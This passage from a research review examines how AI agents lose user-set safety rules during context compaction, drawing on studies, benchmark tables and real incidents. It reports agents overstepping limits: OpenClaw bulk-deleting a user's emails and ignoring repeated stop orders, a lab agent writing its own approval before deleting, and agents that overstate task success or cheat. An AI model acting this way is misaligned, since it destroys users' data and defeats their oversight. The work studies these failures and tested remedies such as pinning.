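A record's usefulness can also change with the circumstances. Chen and Cheng simulated 64 versions of their "Friday" example, in which an assistant can save either the new date or a link for passing the request on. They changed one detail at a time. The link became the better record in all 64 versions when the speaker could only advise, when the speaker's authority covered a different project, and when the calendar was unavailable. Changing the speaker's job title without changing their authority never affected the choice.

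These results show why a record's wording alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep it. They can't show how often authority matters in real work, because they follow from the rules of the simulation. Chen and Cheng also tested whether language models can make the choice by asking them directly which record to keep. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 40 of 64 prompts, Gemma 4 31B on 48 and Qwen3.8 27B on 49.

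The models did much better when they only had to report the speaker's authority, the project it covered and whether the calendar was available, and a fixed rule then made the choice. With this method, the smallest model got 60 choices right and the others got 64 each. The larger models could extract every fact they needed, but chose the wrong record about a quarter of the time when they had to apply the rule themselves.

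Changing the penalty for mistakes often reversed the choice too, as in the refund simulation described earlier. In a later version of that simulation, the agent started with outdated estimates that ranked the notes wrongly. Learning from outcomes reduced its loss by 38.5%, even when only about half of them reached it and those arrived late. When the estimates were right from the start, the same learning slightly increased the loss.

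Feedback can also cost more than it saves, as the random checks did in the batch-testing simulation. Each check cost 1.2, and the checks would have broken even at 0.81 each. If the savings had continued at the same rate, they would also have covered the actual cost after about 7,600 batches, but the test had only 5,120.

The result is sensitive to the loss assigned to the worst mistake, releasing a faulty batch. The checks reduced the number of faulty batches the agent released from 280 to 164, but increased the number of sound batches it held back from 730 to 852. If the agent had made the same decisions, the checks would have been worthwhile had each faulty release counted as a loss of just over 13 instead of 8.

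Predicting future needs worked better than keeping the most recent records in a test based on public travel-planning tasks, where later travelers often wanted to join parts of earlier travelers' plans. Keeping the most recent records supplied 211 of the 483 details the agent needed, while a policy that had learned how needs depend on the trip's structure supplied 345. However, that policy was trained with complete information about which records later requests would use, and an agent in actual use would have only part of that information.

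### Setting records aside or deleting them

In Lin and colleagues' comparison of notes and archive searches, DeepSeek Flash wrote up to 4,096 bytes of notes on each history before seeing any questions. For each question, a keyword search could then retrieve another 4,096 bytes from the original text. The table gives the scores when DeepSeek Flash also answered the questions. LongMemEval-S consists of questions about long chat histories, and PersonaMem tests whether a model follows a person's changing preferences.

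| Test | No memory | Notes | Archive search | Notes and search | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 0.167 | 0.397 | 0.524 | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| LongMemEval-S | 0.080 | 0.388 | 0.410 | 0.598 | 0.668 |
| PersonaMem | 0.457 | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.596 | 0.626 |

Adding the archive search to the notes raised the score by 0.210 on LongMemEval-S and 0.155 on LoCoMo. The gain of 0.015 on PersonaMem could be chance. The pattern was the same with GPT-4.1-mini, though the gain on PersonaMem was slightly larger. The combination gave the model up to twice as much text as either method alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra text, but an agent that had deleted the archive would have had only the notes.

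An agent can keep an archive and still answer each question with little input. On LoCoMo, notes and search used about 2,300 input tokens per question, including a share of the input used to write the notes, while the full history used about 32,000. On LongMemEval-S, which has only one question per history, writing the notes took as much input as reading the full history, so the notes saved nothing. RD-Forget has a similar drawback, because its 2,048-token limit applies only to the final selection and a model must reread the stored history for each question.

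Agents sometimes delete information they had room to keep. In a case that Lin and colleagues took from real software and research projects, an agent revised its memory to help with one project and dropped information needed for another project's report. When the researchers put the missing paragraph back, the memory still fit within its 8 KiB limit.

Chen and Cheng tested a policy that protects both the old and the new version of a fact when one replaces the other. In a small store, ordinary compaction gave correct answers about the current fact in 2 of 16 cases. Protecting the new version raised this to 13, and protecting both raised it to 15. Correct answers about the past also rose, from 39 to 42 out of 48. But the policy depends on the system detecting the replacement. In a later test on ordinary conversations with five replacements, the system missed three and rejected the other two.

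These experiments favor setting records aside over deleting them, mainly because a mistaken deletion, unlike a mistaken selection, is permanent. How much safer it is to set records aside depends on how well the agent searches. In the earlier example of a rarely needed record, the expected loss was 10 for deleting it and 1 for keeping it in view. If searches missed an archived copy as often as they missed evidence on LoCoMo, the expected loss from archiving it would be about 1.8 with DeMem, which missed 17%, and 3.5 with similarity search, which missed 34%.

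### Answering questions and taking actions

A question usually contains a clue to the record that answers it. For example, "Where does the user live?" leads a search toward addresses. But a request to tidy an inbox doesn't mention that the user wanted to confirm deletions first, so a search based on the request could easily miss that instruction. The miss rates above may therefore understate how often a search misses standing constraints like this one.

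Remembering a fact correctly doesn't guarantee the right action either. In another case from Lin and colleagues, a model correctly identified the current sources for a report, but then proposed replacing a valid citation. The model would have passed a test that asked only about the sources. The researchers found the mistake only by checking the proposed edit.

The ALFWorld and AppWorld results are more relevant to agents that act, since the agents in these experiments had to carry out whole tasks. Even there, it is important to check what the agent did instead of relying on its own report. Across the four policies in the AppWorld table, the agent reported success on 77% of tasks but succeeded on 36.5%. It claimed success about 60% of the time with both first-in-first-out and summaries, although it succeeded 34.5% of the time with first-in-first-out and 26.2% with summaries.

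Task completion can also be a misleading measure of safety. An agent that has forgotten an instruction to wait may finish more tasks, and finish them sooner, than one that remembers it. In Chen and Cheng's refund simulations, the agent never issued a refund without authority under any retention policy, but this was because a separate program checked its permissions. The result is reassuring about that program but doesn't show whether the agent's memory would have kept the rule.

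## What is known from agents in everyday use

The example of an email assistant that loses an instruction to wait closely resembles a real case. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email. She ran it on a Mac mini and sent it messages from her phone.

### The inbox incident

In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This worked on what she called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. She wrote, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

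A screenshot Yue posted shows that the agent then ran commands to delete messages in bulk, including one labeled "Nuclear option" for everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

The screenshot is good evidence of the commands and the ignored messages. The wording of the original instruction comes only from Yue's own account, which seems credible because it makes her look careless. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the toy inbox.

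The cause is less certain. Yue told another commenter that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act without approval. The model may also have failed to follow her instruction even though it survived compaction. OpenClaw saves its compaction summaries, so someone with access to Yue's computer could check whether the summary included her instruction.

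Losing the first instruction to compaction may explain why the agent started deleting messages, but compaction doesn't explain why it ignored the stop messages. OpenClaw summarizes older messages and keeps recent ones word for word, and the stop messages were only minutes old.

The agent later admitted that it had violated her instructions, apologized, and saved a new rule to get approval before acting. The apology is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can easily produce one after a complaint, whatever went wrong. But the new rule is less likely to be lost than the old one, because the agent wrote it in a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware.

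Accounts differ on how much Yue lost:

- Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox.
- Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the number at over 200.
- The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* has the agent trashing and archiving hundreds, so it may not have deleted all of them.
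- The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete emails".

The "entire inbox" version doesn't fit the screenshot well, because the command excluded recent messages and those on the keep list. "Hundreds" seems the most likely figure, but anything more exact would be unreliable.

Yue's weeks of testing were almost no help in predicting this failure, because the toy inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction.

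### An agent that forgot what it owned

The same month, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away nearly half a million dollars after a memory reset. Its creator, Nik Pash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Days before the giveaway, a stranger had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. Then a crash forced Pash to restart the agent in a new session.

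According to SolanaFloor, the agent still had its identity files and long-term notes, but it had lost the conversation that contained its wallet balance. It also remembered that it usually bought tokens and sent them to people who asked for money. When someone asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It assumed all 52 million tokens were from the new purchase and sent them.

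Pash's account explains why the agent sent the wallet's full balance. ChainCatcher reports another suggestion, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point and sent 52,439,283. That error would have matched the full balance only by coincidence. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misread request, but that entry is an AI-generated summary and is weaker evidence than the owner's account.

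This agent lost a fact in a crash rather than an instruction through compaction, but the case is still a clear example of a missing safety-relevant consideration. The agent's notes didn't show that a fact was missing, and the wrong conclusion seemed reasonable without it. Comparing its balance before and after the purchase would have prevented the mistake, even if the agent didn't remember the gift.

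### How much two cases can show

These cases show that agents in real use can do serious damage after losing part of their memory. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent compacted its history and nothing went wrong. Two reports are consistent with a failure rate of one session in a hundred, if people rarely report failures, or one in a million.

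The reports are also selective. Yue's case became famous partly because her job is to keep AI under control. An agent that loses a preference rarely makes the news, and if it loses a prohibition but happens not to break it, there is nothing to report. The records of Yue's case are not independent evidence. The AI Incident Database lists a single press report, and the text of the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is AI-generated.

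VelvetShark, who wrote *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, helps maintain OpenClaw's code and has used the agent daily for more than two months. In VelvetShark's experience, the most common reason by far for an agent to forget something is that the user mentioned it only in conversation and nobody saved it to a file. This testimony is useful, but VelvetShark gives no counts.

Neither case has a control. Nobody can rerun Yue's evening with the instruction still available to the agent to see whether it would have waited, though researchers have since repeated the inbox case in a laboratory.

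### What people ask agents to remember

There is better data on the instructions that people write in advance. Developers who use coding agents often keep configuration files that describe a project and how the agent should work on it. For *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) collected 396,934 of these files from 54,628 public GitHub repositories. Two annotators then sorted 2,000 items from 200 of the repositories into five types.

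| Type of item | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | How other programs connect to the server | 31.4% |
| Procedure | Which tests to run before merging code | 28.7% |
| Preference | How far to indent each line | 14.2% |
| Past event | What someone rewrote yesterday | 13.4% |
| Constraint | Never prescribe a drug that is unsafe for the patient | 12.3% |

Constraints are the smallest group, so a summary that treats every item alike will consist mostly of other things. But because there are so few constraints, an agent could keep all of them in little space. If they are about as long as other items, they take up about an eighth of the total.

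Finding the constraints is harder because software usually can't just copy one section. In a sample of 200 configurations, 74% had no constraints under a heading such as "Rules" or "Safety". In a check on 200 items, a human annotator and a language model agreed 95% of the time on whether an item was a constraint, but much less often on which of the five types it was. The 12% figure is therefore more reliable than the split between procedures and beliefs.

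Public coding projects may not resemble a company's private files, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge, and they resemble a personal inbox even less. The files in these projects also don't include what people tell an agent in conversation, which is how Yue gave her instruction.

### Warnings that are not commands

Some of the most important safety information is worded as a statement of fact rather than a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model to classify 564 safety sentences from the official labels of 30 drugs. Plain statements of fact made up 49.8% and commands 22.5%. The rest were conditional or passive sentences. Among 36 legal clauses, 61.1% were statements and 22.2% were commands. A second judge relabeled 100 of the sentences and agreed 96% of the time on which were plain statements.

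"The patient is allergic to penicillin" doesn't forbid anything, but a medical agent that loses this fact could recommend a dangerous drug. The visiting cousin's remark about her sesame allergy and the fact that Lobstar Wilde already owned 52 million tokens were also plain statements. A summarizer that looks for words such as "never" and "must" could miss all three. Classifiers that look for safety rules have the same problem.

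The drug-label figures come from professionally written warnings, so they don't show how ordinary users phrase things. The instructions in the GitHub files were mostly commands. How much the wording matters therefore depends on the job, and it probably matters more for a medical agent than a coding agent.

### What current products keep and drop

According to developers' documentation, how likely an instruction is to survive compaction depends heavily on where the user put it. This documentation describes how a product is supposed to work, not how often it works that way, and the details change between versions. The table gives the rules for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, based on the company's *Explore the context window*.

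| Where the instruction is | What happens to it at compaction |
|---|---|
| In the conversation | It survives only if the summary includes it |
| In the project's main instruction file | Claude Code reloads it from disk |
| In a rule that applies only to certain files | It is gone until the agent opens a matching file |
| In a skill (a set of instructions for one kind of task) that the agent has used | Claude Code reloads it up to a size limit, dropping the oldest skills first |
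| In a hook (a separate program that runs at set points) | Compaction does not affect it |

The conversation summary is meant to cover the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, files, errors, pending tasks and current work. An instruction to wait could fit under "requests and intent", but the list has no separate item for limits on what the agent may do. For instructions that disappear after compaction, Anthropic advises users to move anything said only in conversation into the main instruction file. It also warns that the model may not follow that file strictly, and recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

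After compaction, rules that apply only to certain files return when the agent reads, writes or edits a matching file. Anthropic doesn't list deletion among these triggers, so an agent could apparently delete a folder without first reloading the rule that protects it.

Some losses are deliberate and mostly harmless because the agent keeps a pointer to what is missing. Claude Code reopens up to five recently changed files after compaction, but Anthropic explains that it restores only the location of a file longer than 5,000 tokens. Anthropic also lets developers clear old tool results while keeping a record that the agent used the tool.

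OpenClaw also keeps the full conversation on disk, but the model sees only the summary and recent messages. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, users aren't notified when a conversation is summarized unless they ask to be. By default, the summarizer prioritizes preserving identifiers, such as file names and message numbers. That setting doesn't cover instructions, so a summary could keep the details the agent needs to find a message but omit the rule against deleting it.

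OpenClaw has a safeguard called a memory flush, in which the agent saves important notes to disk shortly before compaction. OpenClaw (2026) had documented it by mid-February, before Yue's incident. But the agent has to recognize what is important, and sometimes the flush doesn't run. With a 200,000-token context window and the default settings, it should run at about 176,000 tokens. If a conversation has reached 170,000 tokens and the agent then reads 35,000 tokens of email, the total exceeds the window. VelvetShark explains that OpenClaw then compacts everything at once, without a flush. Large inboxes make this more likely, though it isn't known whether it happened to Yue.

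Users of some products can't check what the agent kept after compaction. OpenAI offers developers a form of compaction that produces an encrypted record, which it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". When OpenClaw runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it records that compaction happened but can't show the user a readable summary or a list of what Codex kept. To find out whether an instruction was still there, someone in Yue's position would have to ask the agent or watch what it did.

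## Experiments on safety rules lost from an agent's working memory

Researchers can find out what losing a rule does by running an agent through the same task with and without the rule in its context window. Such experiments can also distinguish deletion, where compaction removes the rule from the window, from fading influence, where the rule's text is still in the window but the model no longer follows it.

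### The inbox case in the laboratory

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, to re-create Summer Yue's incident. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model far behind the best current ones. They asked it to suggest what to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". Nothing else prevented the agent from using its delete tool, and none of the scripted replies gave it permission. The software compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens.

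The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it.

The summarizer used OpenClaw's prompt, which has a section for "constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user". Even with this section, the summaries did not reliably preserve constraints.

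The 100 sessions are not independent, because Wang and colleagues made 20 runs, compacted each one once, and continued from each summary five times with different phrases, such as "Keep going." Counted by run, the instruction survived in 5 of 20 summaries, and there were no deletions in 20 runs before compaction. Even if the true rate of early deletions were 14%, 20 runs would show none about one time in twenty. The increase after compaction is convincing, but the 30% figure is only a rough estimate.

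When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so losing the instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it. In one session the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The scripted replies kept urging the agent to continue, which may have encouraged the deletions.

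### How often a summary keeps a constraint

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints, such as a ban on sending emails for the user, in long histories of chat, tool use and research. On average, the summaries were about 182 times shorter than the histories and kept 17% of the constraints. A language model judged whether each constraint was still present, and a human who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with them all.

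This average covers 24 combinations of compaction method and type of history, with results from 0% to 98%. A quarter of the combinations used methods that cut text without writing a summary, and these methods kept almost none of the constraints. The table gives the share of constraints kept by two of the models that wrote summaries.

| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
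| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a constraints section | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a constraints section | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

With the same model and prompt, retention was 98% for research and 6.7% for chat, so the 17% average is a poor forecast for any particular product. The chat figure may also be too low, because each chat history combined many separate conversations, about 128 on average for the shorter histories. A summarizer might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though the user had said it applied for the rest of the session.

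Retention was much higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% with 10,000 tokens of tool use. Summaries hardly get longer as the history grows. With the constraints-section prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 631 tokens about one ten times as long, so each instruction had to fit alongside far more material in nearly the same space.

Whether a constraint survives compaction also depends on its position in the history. With the same prompt and 100,000 tokens of tool use, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the start of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from just before compaction. This is a problem because people often set limits when they first assign a task.

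Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints that people had written for their own purposes in reports of real software problems, and paired them with records of agents working on those problems. The best summarizer kept only 28.6% of the constraints. But when a model had to choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that broke it, it chose correctly 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, even with a method that had kept only 0.8% of the constraints. The agents had worked with the constraints in view, so what remained of the record may have contained clues. In other cases the right action may have been obvious. The 28.6% figure therefore doesn't show how often an agent would break the constraints.

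Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, got a more encouraging figure from 44 real sessions with Claude Code. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. But summaries dropped only 6.2% of the constraints that described what to build, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

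Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a record of what it must not do. The agent can also often work out from its files what it was building, but a prohibition the user gave in conversation may exist nowhere else.

### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then does something the rule would have prevented. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with simulated office tasks. In each session, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It did some ordinary work and then received a request it could carry out only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call, so the result did not depend on anyone's judgment.

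Chen tested nine rules on seven models, with three runs of each combination. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. When the models had never received the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, so compaction removed much, but not all, of the rules' effect.

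A language model also judged whether the rule had survived in 405 compacted histories from five of the models. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the rule had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. Two-thirds of these histories came from tests in which an adversary was trying to get the rule removed. When three judges voted on 81 compaction sessions, the agent again never broke the rule where it had survived, and broke it in 40% of the sessions where it had not.

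This pattern could have another explanation, since some tasks might both tempt the agent more and leave less room in the summary. To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries that GLM-5.1 received. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed it from the summary and never when Chen put it back, which is direct evidence that deletion causes violations.

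GLM-5.1 also followed the rules when given an unshortened history of 5,900 tokens, so Chen concludes that length was not the cause. That conclusion holds for Chen's sessions, but 5,900 tokens is too short to test whether rules lose influence in the much longer histories of real agents.

### Who wrote the summary

Products can use one model to write the summary and another to continue the work. Chen tried every pairing of three models on the five organization-specific rules. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent broke the rule.

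| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed almost immune to the problem, but it broke the rules in about half of the sessions when another model wrote the summary. GLM's summaries protected all three agents. The violation rate varied with both the summarizer and the agent. It ranged from 9% to 60% across summarizers, averaged over agents, and from 29% to 55% across agents, averaged over summarizers. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent is therefore too strong. With only 15 sessions for each pairing, the exact figures are uncertain, but developers who test an agent with one summarizer shouldn't assume that the results will hold with another.

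GLM's protection may also depend on how the software prompts it for a summary. When Chen used the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions.

When Chen lowered the length limit on the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few real summaries are as short as 15 words, but a high length limit does not guarantee safety. Some of Wang and colleagues' summaries were longer than 300 words and still lost most constraints, probably because they had to cover far more history.

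Deleting text can be just as harmful as summarizing it. In Chen's tests, keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of sessions, compared with 26% when a language model wrote a summary. Always keeping the oldest message led to no violations, because that message contained the rule.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests instead that agents lose constraints because their memory is rewritten, not because it is shortened. Part of its evidence is a study in which agents solved as many coding problems when software replaced old tool results with placeholders as when a model summarized them. But as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods in that study left the original task prompt in view, so neither could have lost the rules in that prompt.

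### Rules that training does not teach

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for Chen's five organization-specific rules, but by only 6 points for the four general safety norms.

| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 points |
| Do not email anyone outside the company | 62 points |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 points |
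| Do not delete data from a live database | 14 points |
| Do not reveal a customer's Social Security number | 0 points |

A model that has lost the rule about Social Security numbers will usually still refuse to reveal one, because its training has made it reluctant to. But its training can't have taught it this company's $100 spending limit, so once that rule is lost, a $150 purchase looks like an ordinary, helpful action.

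Safety tests that use only general norms could therefore miss the problem. In the inbox case, the instruction to wait is more like the spending limit, because deleting old newsletters is fine unless this user has asked the agent not to.

Even organization-specific rules survived when they were in the system message, which many products exempt from compaction. In a test with three models, violations did not increase for rules in that message, but they rose by 50 points for rules in a user's instruction, 45 points for rules in a memory entry and 33 points for rules in a tool's output.

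### Repeated compaction

Zerhoudi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt from Claude Code's compaction command to compact 20 sets of agent instructions five times. Each round halved the length. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% did.

If every rule had an independent 53% chance of surviving each round, about 4% would be left after five rounds (0.53^5 ≈ 0.04). The actual figure of about 10% implies that rules surviving the first round had, on average, about a 66% chance of surviving each later one. A likely reason is that some rules are easier to keep than others, perhaps because of their wording or position. For example, if half the rules had a 72% chance of surviving each round and the other half had a 34% chance, 53% would survive the first round and about 10% would survive all five. Most of the rules lost early would then be from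 the more vulnerable half.

With only 20 sets of instructions, however, the gap between 4% and 10% could partly be chance, especially if rules in the same set tend to survive or disappear together. Some evidence suggests that facts do this. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent had to carry a block of ten facts through more than a hundred compactions. Each summary kept either all ten facts or none. In the run where the agent had no separate memory, 106 of 108 summaries kept none.

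Zerhoudi and colleagues' scoring of the summaries may also have affected the 53%. They cut off text over the length limit, so a rule near the end of an overlong summary counted as lost. On the other hand, their automatic test counted a rule as preserved if its key words were still there. In a sample of rules counted as preserved, human annotators judged that 28% had become weaker, usually because a qualification was missing.

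Other studies found that losses accumulate over repeated compactions. In Chen's sessions, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing software under three rules, which banned copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that was not original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Some of this rise may reflect a change in which models were still running. At the lowest compaction threshold, the two GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run, so they may account for most of the later summaries.

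### Rules that lose influence while still in view

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials in which the full conversation stayed in the agent's context window. Agents investigated a simulated failure of a web application. Near the start, each agent read a policy with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, a scripted user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked whether the report followed the rules.

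Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Even at turn 25, the history was far shorter than the context window, so the ban was still in the context but had less influence on the output.

That decline is for one prohibition in one of 12 models, and other results show that models can keep following prohibitions and can fail to meet requirements. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but it followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time at every depth. The study recorded results for each rule separately in only four models. Of these, Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in 2 of 363 trials. Qwen 3.5 increasingly broke the ban on bullet points, but it also left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth.

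The statistical evidence of decay is also weaker than it may seem. The study reports a p-value below 10^−33 for the claim that Mistral broke prohibitions more often than requirements overall, but the p-value for this gap growing over time is 0.04.

One explanation is that the policy has less effect as more text accumulates after it. In support of this, adding descriptions of 20 extra tools, about 10,000 tokens, lowered Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 5 from 73% to 50%. Another explanation is that the model copies its own earlier replies, whether they followed a rule by including an incident number or broke one by using bullet points. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. It also tested only formatting rules, so it doesn't show whether compliance with a rule like "never reveal a password" would decline at the same rate.

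Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether models still remember the rules they break. They made two copies of the conversation at a chosen turn, then had the model answer the next request in one and restate the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the rule, it could still state it. Asking an agent whether it remembers a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow the rule.

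Zhu and Yuan found little decline as conversations grew. Averaged over seven models, the share of successful replies was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception. Its share was 62.4% overall and fell by 10 points. The conversations were short, so these results don't rule out a larger decline over a day of work.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that a constraint can lose much of its influence in a long history. They gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between an answer that followed a constraint and one that broke it. When the constraint was at the start of an uncompacted history of 100,000 tokens, the model chose the answer that followed it 59% to 71% of the time, compared with about half the time when there was no constraint. When the constraint came right after a summary, the model chose correctly at least 93% of the time.

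Avoiding compaction therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. On the tool-use histories, two smaller models followed the constraints more often after compaction than with the full history (59.8% versus 45.7% for one, and 45.8% versus 39.3% for the other), although most of the summaries omitted the constraint.

### Comparing the measures

Some of these studies check whether a rule is still in a summary, some ask a model to choose an answer, and others examine what an agent does. Wang and colleagues tested the same six constraints with both multiple-choice questions and free responses, including tool calls. The table gives the share of responses that followed the constraint, excluding free responses that were too unclear to judge.

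| What the model could see | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Summary with the constraint added after it | 97.0% | 99.7% |

Compaction lowered compliance by about 17 points with multiple choice and 42 points with free responses. Multiple-choice tests may understate the danger, because a model that has lost the constraint will still choose correctly about half the time when it has only two options. Without the constraint, an agent free to do anything usually does what the request seems to call for.

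Checking summaries for missing safety information can overstate the risk when a model would have behaved safely anyway. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested agents on 200 medical scenarios. Sonnet's summaries kept the safety information in 81% of them, compared with 100% for the full text. But the agent's share of correct decisions fell only from 96.5% to 92.5%, perhaps because the model's existing knowledge covered many of the dangers.

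Tool calls are the best evidence about harm, but the rates depend on how often the test includes a request that conflicts with the rule. All of Chen's sessions ended with such a request. A real agent might work for weeks without receiving one, so the 30% figure can't be applied to ordinary use.

Studies of agents' actions also need to measure behavior before compaction, for comparison. Salle and colleagues found that agents that cheated while rebuilding software had started cheating before the first summary. Without that comparison, it would have been easy to blame the cheating on rules missing from the summary. An agent that is already breaking a rule may even be less likely to include it in its summary, in which case the violation would cause the omission.

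The studies' figures for how much survives compaction are 17%, 53% and 81%. Much of the difference comes from what they tested. Wang and colleagues' summaries were a tiny fraction of the original length, Zerhoudi and colleagues only halved the text, and Salle and colleagues' figure includes descriptions of what to build. All three found that summarizers drop rules even when the prompt asks them to include the rules. Wang and colleagues found, as did Chen, that agents are much more likely to follow a rule if it is present after compaction. The remedies in the next section are meant to ensure that it is.

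It is less clear whether better models will solve the problem, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. In Salle and colleagues' software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex. But when Zerhoudi and colleagues halved the instructions once, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 45% of the safety rules, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano kept 52%.

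## Tested ways to keep safety rules in memory

The simplest remedy is to ask the summarizer to keep the user's rules, but this only partly works. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the general prompt asking the summarizer to keep every instruction that should govern later replies. On the long chat histories, this raised the share of constraints kept from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B. Users can also emphasize a rule. On the tool-use histories, adding "This is an important constraint" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9.1% to 22.0%. It is more reliable to store the rules where the summarizer can't drop them.

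### Pinning

Pinning exempts chosen items from compaction so that they stay in the context word for word. In Chen's version, the software keeps the rules in a separate store, puts them back after every compaction, and checks that they are in the new context. In the office tasks where compaction had led to violations in 30% of sessions, pinning reduced the rate to zero for all seven models. There were no violations in 189 sessions, so the true rate for tasks like these is probably below 2%.

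A pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. If an agent could view only 2,048 tokens at once, 43 such rules would fill that space.

Pinning could also have made agents refuse too much, so Chen gave three models similar requests that the rules allowed, such as spending less than the limit. The agents refused 1% of these requests with pinned rules and 10% with the original, uncompacted history, and carried out the rest. Chen suggests that stating a rule clearly helps an agent tell what the rule permits from what it forbids.

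Rules in the system message survive compaction too, but users often can't edit that message. Labeling outside material as untrusted, a common defense against malicious instructions, left violations at 43%, because a label can't restore a rule that the summary has dropped.

These tests show how well pinning works once the software has the right rule, but not how well software can find the rules in a long conversation.

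### Collecting rules as the user gives them

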